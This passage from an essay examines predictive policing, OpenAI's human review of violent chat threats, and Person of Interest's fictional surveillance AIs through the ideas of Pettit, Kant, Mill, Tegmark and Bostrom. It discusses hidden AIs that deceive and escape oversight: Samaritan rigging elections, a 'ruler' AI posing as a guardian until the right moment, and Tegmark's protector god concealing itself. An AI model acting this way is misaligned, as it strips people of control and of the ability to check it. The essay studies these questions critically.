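The results were much better among the men whom outreach workers had referred. Their arrests for shootings and murders fell by 79%, and the number of them shot or killed fell by 43%. Both changes remained statistically significant after the adjustment. Bhatt and colleagues found that the improvement was concentrated among outreach referrals whom the algorithm also rated as higher risk, which suggests that people and algorithms may choose better together than either does alone. An outreach worker may know which man has just fallen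 out with a rival or is ready to accept help, and arrest records don't include this information. The researchers had planned to analyze outreach referrals separately before they saw the results, which makes the finding more credible. However, the trial's main result was inconclusive, and the finding still needs to be replicated.

READI's staff also needed the men's consent. Nearly half of the men never started, and staff did not spy on them to find out why. This was more honest than secret surveillance, but it limited what the programme could do. Finch could save Wheeler, the prosecutor in the first episode, without convincing him that he was in danger. A programme that depends on consent will miss people who do not see the threat coming or do not trust the person warning them.

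### Closures, bans and new projects

Chicago stopped using its list in November 2019, after later versions had scored about 400,000 people. The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in April 2020 and blamed pandemic budget pressures. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. A larger company, SoundThinking, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own software for directing patrols, but told The Markup that it had not bought the code that predicts crime.

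Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale or use in the EU of AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The ban does not cover ordinary forecasts of where crime will occur.

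Sibyl treats people as criminals because of a mental reading, which looks like exactly what the Act forbids. The first Chicago list is harder to judge because it predicted victims rather than killers. The Machine's numbers would be hard to judge for a similar reason. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, so it would probably not stop a government from receiving relevant numbers.

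In Britain, the Ministry of Justice has studied whether more data could help identify people likely to kill. The campaign group Statewatch published documents about the work in April 2025. The ministry first called it the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed it Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment. It said the project was only research, meant to find out whether police data would improve the risk assessments that prison and probation staff already make. Statewatch said the data included people without convictions, among them victims of crime, which the ministry denied. Because murder is rare, any tool that came out of the research would also risk flagging many people who would never kill.

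AI companies have begun to face a version of Finch's problem, because some people describe violent plans to chatbots. In August 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that when its systems detect a user who seems to be planning to harm others, they pass the conversation to a small team of human reviewers. The reviewers can close the account, and the company may tell the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said it was not reporting users who might harm only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

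These reviewers have the user's own words to go on, which is more than the Machine gives Finch, but they cannot follow the user for a few days to see whether the threat is real. If they report too readily, police will visit people who were writing a thriller or venting after an argument. But the company may know about a danger and tell no one if reviewers wait for clear proof of an imminent attack, much as the government in *Person of Interest* does with irrelevant numbers.

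### How the real systems differ from those on screen

| | On screen | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The Machine draws on calls, emails, payments and cameras. Sibyl scans people's minds, and Precrime relies on psychic visions. | Mostly police records. PredPol used the time, place and type of reported crimes, and Chicago's first list used shared arrests. |
| Accuracy | The Machine and the precogs are almost never wrong about who will be involved. | PredPol's squares captured about 4% of the targeted crimes in Los Angeles. About 17% of the 500 people whom Heller and colleagues' model ranked highest were shot. |
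| Secrecy | Almost nobody knows that the Machine exists. The public knows about Precrime and Sibyl but not about their flaws. | Police bought PredPol openly, though residents seldom saw its forecasts. One Chicago district formally warned people on the list. READI's staff approached men openly. |
| Response | Finch's team investigates and intervenes. Precrime arrests people, and Sibyl has them treated, confined or killed. | Extra patrols, more contact with police, or an offer of work and therapy. In Plainfield, police did nothing with the forecasts. |

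## Does Person of Interest criticise surveillance or make it comfortable?

Critics disagree about the politics of *Person of Interest*, partly because the Machine is hardly ever wrong, whereas real forecasts of violence are wrong about most of the people they name. Some critics see the series as a warning, because officials kill to keep the system secret and Samaritan takes power without most people noticing. Others find it reassuring, because the Machine is kind and viewers learn to watch through its cameras. Both sides have good evidence, but the series criticises the people who control surveillance much more than it criticises surveillance itself.

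### Critics who changed their minds

In *Man vs. Machine vs. Machine*, a short notice for the libertarian magazine Reason, Soave finds "countless examples of the folly of letting government sacrifice liberty for security". The Peak's *How Person of Interest resisted falling into the post-9/11 TV trap* (2016) contrasts the series with crime dramas that borrow a headline for one episode. It says *Person of Interest* addresses the larger question of whether technology will become our friend or our master.

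David Grondin, a political scientist in Ottawa, has written on both sides of this question. In *Publicizing the US National Security State through Entertainment* (2014), he treats the series as a dystopia that supports a critique of the government's overreach. In *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance* (2023), he and Hogue argue that the series joins in the hype about big data "while banalizing surveillance". They think it could have examined the politics of algorithms but was too uncritical of AI's ability to detect threats.

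Two more seasons aired between the two articles, and the last one changed another scholar's mind. The curator's note in MediaCommons' *Terror TV and Person of Interest* cites its writer's earlier essay, written before the fifth season, which found the show's picture of inescapable surveillance "anything but sanguine". After watching the ending, the writer concluded that the series had restored viewers' trust in automated security.

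### What does the opening narration complain about?

In the second-season version of Finch's narration, which Grondin quotes in full, Finch begins by accusing the government of having a machine that "spies on you" at every hour. He then says that the machine also sees violent crimes involving ordinary people, whom the government considers "irrelevant", and adds, "We don't." His complaint has shifted from the spying to the government's ignoring much of what it finds, and he wants somebody to act on more of it.

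The narration therefore supports the reassuring reading, but the writers twice used it to undermine that reading. In the second-season episode "Relevance", command lines interrupt the usual opening and switch the Machine to its other list. Shaw then kills people whose names came from the same system that helps Finch rescue strangers. In the third season, Peter Collier of Vigilance confronts Finch and recites the show's premise as an accusation against the government. io9's *Person of Interest Is Making Political Science Fiction Relevant Again* praises this scene because it briefly forces viewers to see the Machine as a step backward for democratic freedom.

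### Looking through the Machine's cameras

*Person of Interest* makes its establishing shots, the brief views of a street or building that show where the next scene takes place, look like security footage. According to American Cinematographer (2012), the crew filmed the surveillance images with small digital cameras, including GoPros. The Arts Desk was unimpressed, calling the result a "reality-style wrapper" around a comic-book hero.

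Max Rook, in PopOptiq's *Person of Interest*, also took the effect for a gimmick at first, then realised that each of these shots shows what the Machine sees. This is clear in the first-season finale, "Firewall", when Reese looks up at a street camera and asks for help after Root has kidnapped Finch. The editing cuts between Reese and the camera as it would between two people talking. Abigail Nussbaum, in PopMatters' *This Is the Next World*, describes the shock of realising that the footage had been a character's point of view all along.

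This technique makes surveillance easier to like. When a virus infects the Machine in the second season, the pictures break up, and viewers worry that the watching might stop. The flashbacks also depend on the Machine's recordings, which scroll back along a timeline to the right moment. *Serial Surveillance*, a 2018 article in Film Quarterly, describes using surveillance to tell stories out of order as a wider trend in television. In *Person of Interest*, viewers learn about Finch's past from memories he ordered the Machine to erase, and probably few of them wished he had succeeded. Rook notices that some flashbacks show events no camera could have recorded. He forgives the inconsistency, but it makes the Machine seem to have no blind spots.

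The same technique can also frighten people. When Greer's company activates Samaritan in "Beta", a third-season episode, black text on white replaces the Machine's familiar display. Nussbaum contrasts the Machine's chaotic collage with Samaritan's clean, orderly screens. Samaritan uses the same street cameras to hunt the characters viewers had got used to watching through them. This is the series' best visual argument against building such a network, since whoever controls it next can use it for something else. But viewers can also reach the more comfortable conclusion that the cameras are fine as long as the right AI controls them.

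### The threat that nobody questions

Nussbaum's main political objection is that the series takes for granted that more terrorist attacks would have followed September 11 without the Machine. She says this "fatally undermines" its attempts to question the surveillance state. io9 similarly calls highly effective NSA surveillance one of the show's two fantasies, the other being an organised privacy underground.

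Finch's testimony at the Vigilance trial is a good test of this objection. He says the Machine stopped 54 attacks. In 2013, the director of the NSA defended his agency's programmes by saying they had helped in 54 terrorism cases, and critics in Congress soon disputed how much they had contributed. The writers may have intended the echo as a joke, but the series gives viewers no reason to doubt Finch's number. It leaves them to ask whether saving those people justified the secrecy and the killings, but not whether the surveillance worked.

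The showrunners had also thought carefully about the danger that officials would use the system against political rivals. They told Smithsonian magazine that their simplest solution was a black box that takes in everything and "spits out the right answers". They compared it to Gmail, which people accepted because Google promised that only a machine would read their emails.

That protects people from officials who want to browse private lives, but it doesn't reduce what the system collects. It also depends on the answers being right, since a person who cannot see the evidence cannot dispute it. The series does show the Machine making terrible mistakes in "SNAFU", when it hires an assassin to kill Reese. But the team repairs it by the end of the episode, so viewers can treat the errors as a fault in one damaged machine.

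### What can ordinary people do?

*The Discourse of Fear in American TV Fiction* (Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez, 2016) makes the most detailed case that *Person of Interest* makes surveillance comfortable. It examines the first four seasons using the work of the sociologist Frank Furedi, who argues that since September 11, Western societies have acted on the mere possibility of a disaster instead of asking how likely it is. On this view, a story can make surveillance acceptable by making people afraid, even if it also makes the government look bad.

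Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez acknowledge that the series shows police corruption, illegal detention and torture, but call these "very timid hints at a critique". They think the series teaches viewers that anyone might be an enemy and that ordinary people are helpless. By their count, the numbers belonged to 16 victims and 7 perpetrators in the first season, and to 20 victims and 1 perpetrator in the third.

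These figures support only half of their argument. In the third season, about 95% of the people in trouble need protection, which hardly teaches viewers to suspect strangers. The figures do fit the claim about helplessness, because most of the victims can only wait for Finch's team to save them. The team's methods also don't fit Furedi's theory very well. He describes people who act before they have evidence, whereas Reese usually spends days finding out what a number means.

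Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez are more convincing when they point out that the heroes never consider political action. Nathan Ingram tries to tell a reporter about the Machine, and officials kill him. Henry Peck tries to do the same, and Finch talks him out of it. Vigilance does tell the public, but Greer secretly created the group for his own purposes. Detective Carter shows that lawful reform can work by bringing down a ring of corrupt police, but nobody like her in the series takes on mass surveillance.

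In a Korean study, Rhee identifies blind faith in machines as one of the show's warnings and also finds a message about people's control over their own data. Rhee argues that the series is concerned first with the attitude citizens should have towards AI, and only then with which kinds would be convenient to develop.

The two studies are compatible if a story can move its audience to do what its characters cannot. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* ends in total defeat, and few readers think George Orwell was recommending obedience. But *Person of Interest*, unlike Orwell's novel, shows benevolent surveillance saving somebody every week, so its viewers can hope that Finch's team arrives in time, which is a pleasant alternative to political action.

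### The comfort of the ending

The fifth season begins by undermining that hope. The opening narration breaks up, Greer's voice cuts in to tell viewers that they asked for this, and the labels on the heroes change to mark them as threats. The MediaCommons note argues that the episodes then undo this effect by making the Machine female and sentimental. In the last two episodes, the Machine has the face and voice of the dead Root, remembers what Finch taught it and speaks of sacrifice. The note argues that grief in such dramas lets the audience feel bad while watching a violent act without feeling bad about the act itself.

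In the finale, viewers mourn Reese, and then a payphone rings for Shaw and the Machine starts sorting pedestrians again. Officials no longer control it, Finch has left, and nobody in the street has agreed to be watched. If the same scene had used Samaritan's white screen, it would have been a horror ending.

Catholic World Report's *Who watches the watchers?*, by the medievalist Sandra Miesel, shows how attractive the ending can be. Miesel values the series for defending free will and says it teaches that people "cannot be protected against their wishes nor controlled for their own good". She still welcomes the surviving Machine as "a sort of electronic angel", a sleepless watcher with a loving gaze.

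The Machine does not always live up to her description. It put Reese on a flight he had not chosen and sent Finch to the wrong roof. It usually leaves strangers free to run their own lives, but they have no say in whether it watches them. A viewer can admire how the Machine treats people and still object to this lack of consent, but the ending makes the objection easy to forget.

### Does the series change what viewers think?

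Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez say the series works to shape social attitudes and reinforces the order that emerged after September 11. They base this on their reading of the episodes and on other scholars' work about television and fear. They did not survey or test any viewers, so their claim about its effect on the audience is a hypothesis.

Comparing fans with everyone else would not show whether the series changes attitudes to surveillance, because people who already worry about surveillance may be more likely to watch. A better study would randomly assign people to watch a typical rescue episode, "Relevance" or an unrelated drama, then ask them all whether the government should read private messages without a warrant, and ask again some months later. This would still measure the effect of only one episode, whereas regular viewers followed these characters for five years.

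The Pew poll from June 2013, in which more than half of Americans accepted the NSA's tracking of telephone records, doesn't show whether *Person of Interest* influenced public opinion. The show had been on the air for nearly two years by then, but most of the country did not watch it. The critics' responses are weak evidence that it influences viewers in different ways, since Soave saw a warning about government in it and Miesel saw an angel. Professional critics may also resist a story's mood more than someone watching after work.

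### Did the series foresee today's AI?

Admirers increasingly praise *Person of Interest* as a forecast. LUCDH's *What Has Become a Reality in Person of Interest* (2024), a post on a Dutch university blog, calls it "less science fiction and more of a prescient warning". Such praise is too general to test, because a series with 103 episodes about technology was bound to get some things right.

Person of Interest was right that software would read people's private messages for signs of violence, and that somebody would have to decide which warnings to act on. OpenAI's reviewers make that decision when ChatGPT users seem to be planning violence. Much as in the series, the promise that only a machine will read your words now has an exception. But OpenAI announced its practice and applies it to its own customers, while the Machine secretly watches everyone.

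The series was less successful at predicting how AI would talk. The Machine first speaks to Reese in disconnected words cut from different people's voices. The science fiction writer Peter Watts loved this in his 2015 Rifters review because the Machine might be awake but was "not remotely like us". Today's chatbots hold fluent conversations, and some people confide in them.

Person of Interest has so far been most wrong about how accurately an AI can predict violence. Heller and colleagues' Chicago model, published in 2024, is among the better real attempts to predict who will be shot, yet most of the people it ranked highest were not shot. An AI that could also read everyone's messages might do better, but murder is so rare that false alarms would still be hard to avoid. If Finch's numbers had been only as reliable as the Chicago model, viewers would have had to watch Reese bug several homes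 needlessly for every person he found in danger.

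## What separates a hidden guardian from a hidden ruler?

John Stuart Mill's harm principle separates the Machine from Samaritan fairly well, because the Machine mostly stops violence while Samaritan tries to improve how people live. But the strangers the Machine saves never agreed to let it watch them, and Philip Pettit, Immanuel Kant and Bernard Williams give reasons to object to a hidden protector even if it treats everyone well.

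### A kind master is still a master

Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, thinks people are free only if no one dominates them. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one party dominates another if it can interfere in some of the other's choices on an arbitrary basis, or at will, even if it never does. He later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", so that domination depends on whether the people under a power have any control over how it acts.

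One of Pettit's examples is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. According to Prospect's *Book review*, her husband Torvald has tremendous power over her but denies her nothing and leaves her choices alone. Pettit doesn't consider her free, because she can do as she likes only while Torvald stays indulgent, though she would be free if freedom just meant being left alone. In an interview, Prospect's *Just freedom*, he says that nobody is free under another's power, "even if that other person is really nice to you".

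Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a superintelligent AI that wished us well would leave us in the position of pets with kind owners. It might never hurt anyone, but we would be safe only because it did not want to hurt us.

The Machine has this kind of power over everyone it watches. It had helped Reese for years before it hired an assassin to kill him in "SNAFU", and that history did not protect him once its judgement failed. Finch can destroy the Machine with a virus, but this does little to protect ordinary New Yorkers, who then depend on Finch's goodwill as well as the Machine's.

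Quentin Skinner, a historian who shares much of Pettit's view, objects to surveillance even when nobody uses the information it collects. The blog post *Nothing to hide so nothing to fear?* quotes his argument that "the mere fact of there being surveillance takes away liberty". Whoever holds the information could use it at any time to limit what you do, and you aren't free just because they choose not to.

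Some things are worse than domination, though. Wheeler, the prosecutor in the first episode, would be dead without the Machine, and he would probably accept its power over him to stay alive. Pettit's account also puts the Machine and Samaritan in the same category, since the public controls neither.

### Could they announce what they are doing?

In "Toward Perpetual Peace" (1795), Kant says that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the principle behind it, is "not consistent with publicity". If announcing a plan would defeat it, that is probably because it wrongs everyone and they would resist it. Kant meant this as a thought experiment, so nobody has to publish anything. John Rawls asks for more in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his just society, people know the basic principles they live under and know that others accept them too.

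The Director's use of hosts clearly fails Kant's test. If the Director announced that it would take over a woman's body just before she died in an accident at 9.15, she would stay at home, and the Director would have no host. Samaritan's rigged election would also fail if the voters knew about it.

Kant admitted that the test does not work in reverse. A policy that would work even if made public may still be unjust, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide it. In *The Forbin Project*, for example, Colossus makes its threats openly.

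### Government House

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who judged actions by how much happiness they produce, thought some actions could be right only if they stayed secret. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reproduces a passage in which he grants that people are generally happier when everyone tells the truth, keeps promises and obeys the law, but adds that anyone who looked only at consequences would often find exceptions to these rules. He concludes that it may be right to do privately what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that this conclusion should itself stay fairly secret.

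Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He was thinking of an elite that decides what is good for a population it does not trust with the reasons. In *The point of view of the universe*, Williams (2009) traces the problem to Sidgwick's demand for complete impartiality, which requires a person to stand back from the habits and attachments that make up his moral character.

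Finch sounds like one of these governors when he tells Reese that people want protection but don't want to know how it works. His team also breaks laws that it would want other people to obey. But he could teach in any school the morality he taught the Machine, that no person is worth more than another. Only the team's exemption from the rules has to stay secret. Samaritan has to hide its values as well, because few people would agree that society should kill its "outliers".

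In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick's view that if consequences decide what is right, it is sometimes right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly. They say that accepting this lets us keep consequentialism while still disapproving of some of its implications. Their argument is persuasive for single acts, such as when Finch gives the analyst Henry Peck a false identity to save his life. It is much more dangerous when used to justify a permanent secret power, because Greer could defend Samaritan with it just as sincerely.

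### Stopping violence and improving lives

Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". The Machine's numbers concern planned violence, so most of its work fits this rule. Samaritan breaks the rule when it experiments on the residents of Maple or rigs an election to get the government it prefers.

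Mill also considers people who have not noticed that they are in danger. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. Wheeler's case is like the first, since he doesn't want to be shot and explaining would take too long. But the Machine could have warned Reese before his flight in "4C", and Finch already knew the danger when the Machine sent him to the wrong roof.

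Mill warned that governments can abuse the power to prevent crimes more easily than the power to punish them, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. Reese's argument for killing Congressman McCourt over a bill is open to the same abuse.

Mill and Pettit can disagree about the same act because they understand freedom differently. Beaumont (2019) explains in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination* that Mill thought coercion could reduce a person's freedom of choice even when it was not domineering. Pettit believes his own theory refutes this claim. Mill would judge the Machine mainly by what it uses its power for, and Pettit by who controls it.

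### The three AIs compared

| Test | The Machine | Samaritan | The Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettit: do the people under its power control it? | No | No | Nobody in the present does, though some people in the future agreed to its rule |
| Kant and Rawls: could it announce its policy? | Mostly not. It could announce the rescues, but not how the team and the government operate | No | No |
| Williams: does a hidden few live by its own rules? | Yes, though its values are mostly ordinary | Yes | Yes, and it hides its reasons even from its agents |
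| Mill: does it use force only to stop harm to others? | Mostly | No | Its aim fits, but its methods don't |

Whether the Machine passes the publicity test depends on how one describes the policy. Finch could publicly announce, "We try to stop murders we know about." Judging by the Pew poll of June 2013, many Americans might also accept a computer that reads everyone's messages. But officials could not announce that they had bombed a ferry terminal to keep the programme secret, and the police would arrest Finch if he announced that he breaks into homes based on a nine-digit number.

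Mill's test may be too lenient on the Machine. Mill was mainly concerned with compulsion, and an AI that silently reads a woman's emails does not compel her to do anything. A person could therefore accept everything the Machine does to stop murders and still think it has wronged the millions of people it watches for no reason.

The Director tries to prevent the near-extinction of humanity, an extremely serious harm to others. But Mill's principle allows force against the people who would cause the harm, and the Director's hosts are mostly bystanders. Aleksander, the boy it ordered its team to leave to his murderers, was also a bystander. The consent of people in 2449 does not help much with Pettit's test either, because it cannot bind people in the 21st century.

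Only Mill's test clearly separates the Machine from Samaritan, so a hidden guardian differs from a hidden ruler in what it uses its power for. But nobody outside the Machine can hold it to its aims. If it decided to start improving people's lives, people would probably not notice, and Pettit would say they had been unfree all along.

### The best defence of the Machine

A defender of the Machine can begin with the duty to rescue. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), Singer imagines walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees that he should wade in, even though it will ruin his clothes. In France and Germany, it is a crime not to help someone in danger when one could do so safely. By the same reasoning, Finch had a duty to help once he could receive the irrelevant numbers, and he failed in that duty every night he erased them.

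The defender can add that the rescues depend on secrecy, because killers who knew about the Machine would avoid its cameras and officials would try to seize it. The Machine shares very little private information, giving people only a number, and it uses far less power than it has. On this view, it is a protector that saves lives while only slightly limiting everyone else's freedom.

The duty to rescue supports Finch's decision to answer the payphone. The government would have run the Machine whether or not he acted on the irrelevant numbers, so ignoring them would have protected nobody's privacy. But the duty doesn't show that he should have built the Machine. The passerby in Singer's example comes across a drowning child by chance, whereas Finch watches everyone to find people in danger.

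A rescuer may also have to answer for the damage he does. In 1910 the Supreme Court of Minnesota made a ship's owners pay for damage to someone else's dock, even though it accepted that the crew had acted prudently in keeping the ship tied there during a violent storm. Mill also says that a person may be responsible "to society" for failing to save a life. The people whose homes Reese searches cannot complain or claim compensation, because they don't know who did it.

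Secrecy about who is under investigation is easier to justify than secrecy about the whole system. The police don't tell suspects about a wiretap while it is running, but the law that allows wiretaps is public. In the United States, federal law generally requires that the main targets be told within 90 days after the order ends, though a judge can postpone this for good reason. The Machine could work similarly. If people knew it existed, some killers would become more careful, but they would struggle to avoid every camera, phone and payment in New York.

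Finch would still have good reason to worry about going public. Officials who knew about the irrelevant list would want to use it, and in Chicago the police treated a list of likely victims as a list of suspects. But officials also killed people to keep the secret, first Ingram and bystanders at the ferry terminal, and later people at Hanford.

The small amount of information in a number protects people from curious officials, but not from the Machine, which knows everything else, or from Finch's team, who spy on them to find out the rest.

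### Does self-restraint count if nobody can check it?

The Machine's restraint matters a great deal to the people it spares, and we can admire the Machine for it. But that restraint should reassure everyone else only if a dangerous AI would have behaved differently in its place.

Suppose you think a hidden AI is equally likely to be a sincere guardian or a ruler waiting for the right moment. If the ruler would act exactly like the guardian until then, ten years of good behaviour should not change your mind. If the ruler has a 10% chance of giving itself away each year, its chance of getting through ten years undetected is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Ten years of good behaviour should then raise your confidence that the AI is a guardian from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.35), or about 74%.

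That calculation assumes you would notice every slip. If secrecy hid nine slips out of ten, you would have only a 1% chance each year of catching the ruler. The ruler would have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without being caught, so your confidence would rise only to about 53%. Viewers of *Person of Interest* can trust the Machine more than the characters can, because they see many of its mistakes on screen.

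The best evidence of the Machine's restraint is that it leaves Finch the password to a virus that could destroy it, which a ruler would hardly do. A copy of the Machine survives, so the sacrifice is less conclusive evidence. Even real restraint would not satisfy Pettit, because Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, also restrains himself, and his wife Nora still needs some control that does not depend on his good intentions.

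### Tegmark's protector god

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines a more powerful hidden protector, a superintelligent AI he calls a "protector god." It watches everything people do, makes many small changes that they take for luck, and hides so well that many people doubt it exists. In the 1930s it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke once it understood his intentions. It could also prevent an accidental nuclear war, or plant ideas for useful inventions in people's sleep.

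*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) lists the protector god beside Tegmark's "benevolent dictator", an AI that everybody knows is in charge and most people approve of. Both want people to be happy. According to Tegmark, the dictator is very good at providing food, safety and pleasure, while the protector god also wants people to feel that their lives have meaning, so it acts only in ways that preserve their "feeling of being in control" of their own destiny.

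Making people feel in control is much easier than giving them control. Even under Samaritan, most people feel that they run their own lives, and a man who misses a job interview because of a staged accident feels as free as before. Tegmark says his imagined AI mostly lets people make their own decisions, which brings it closer to a guardian. But it tries to make them happy, not only to stop violence, so it fails Mill's test more often than the Machine does.

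Tegmark admits that the protector god would have to let some preventable suffering happen to avoid discovery. He compares this to the film *The Imitation Game*, in which British codebreakers know about German submarine attacks but prevent only some of them, so that the Germans won't realise their code is broken. This weakens the argument from the duty to rescue, because the AI would choose not to help some people it could easily save. The AI might also hold back human technology so that nobody can detect it, which would limit what everyone could achieve.

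### When might near-total surveillance be justified?

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a serious argument for watching everyone. Bostrom, a philosopher, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people would have both the desire and the means.

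Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting global economic output by more than half for over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The threat of punishment would not stop people who are willing to die, so a state would have to catch them while they were preparing an attack.

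To show what this might require, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around their neck with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can speak to the wearer or send someone to investigate. If this cost about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1% of global income. He also thinks governments may have to build such a system before they know which danger it must address, since they might get only hours or days of warning.

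The deaths the Machine prevents fall far short of Bostrom's standard for an emergency, which is 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people. Finch credits the Machine with saving 4,000 people before the handover, and the standard is 300,000 times that number. The collapse in *Travelers* would easily meet the standard, but it came largely from climate change and war, and Bostrom says surveillance within countries cannot by itself solve conflicts between them. His argument also gives little support to secrecy, because the surveillance he describes uses a camera worn around the neck, which people would notice.

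Bostrom recognises that a surveillance system built for emergencies could become "turnkey totalitarianism", a dictatorship that someone need only switch on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning about people with "misguided confidence in their own ability to secretly judge the public good". Greer has this confidence in Samaritan, and he needs only the feeds that the government already collects. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate, and showing each only the information it needs. Finch limits what people see by giving them only a number, but nobody outside his small circle has to give permission.

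Bostrom says only that the danger gives governments a reason to strengthen surveillance, and that other reasons might outweigh it. He does not conclude that they should build the Panopticon. Critics sometimes miss this. The online essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* described the Panopticon as a cure for everything, though its author later conceded to a commenter that the wording was sloppy.

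In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković replies that Bostrom says too little about why anyone would want to destroy civilisation. He argues that totalitarian governments help create such people, and that wider surveillance could create more of them even if those in charge mean well. He names the effect after a scientist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. As additions to Bostrom's proposals, he recommends fighting totalitarianism and mapping dangerous technologies in advance.

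Surveillance could plausibly drive people to terrorism, though a novel is weak evidence that it does. In *Person of Interest*, Peter Collier turns violent after surveillance photographs lead to his brother's arrest and suicide. If a system stopped 90% of attackers but made ten times as many people want to attack, as many attacks would succeed as before. If it stopped 99.99%, attackers would have to increase 10,000-fold to cancel the benefit. Ćirković's objection is therefore strongest against the imperfect systems that governments could build.

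In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) takes the proposal for mass surveillance seriously but hopes to find an alternative. He asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would stop catastrophes while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provably" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proof where possible. He is encouraged that most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives, because this leaves obvious improvements to try.

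Nielsen does not say how to build such a system, and he may be too hopeful that oversight would survive a real emergency. But he asks that people other than the system's maker be able to confirm that it is restrained, and the Machine offers no way to do this. Outside inspectors would have to know that the Machine existed and have the power to stop it if they found something wrong. Its numbers could still be kept secret during a rescue.
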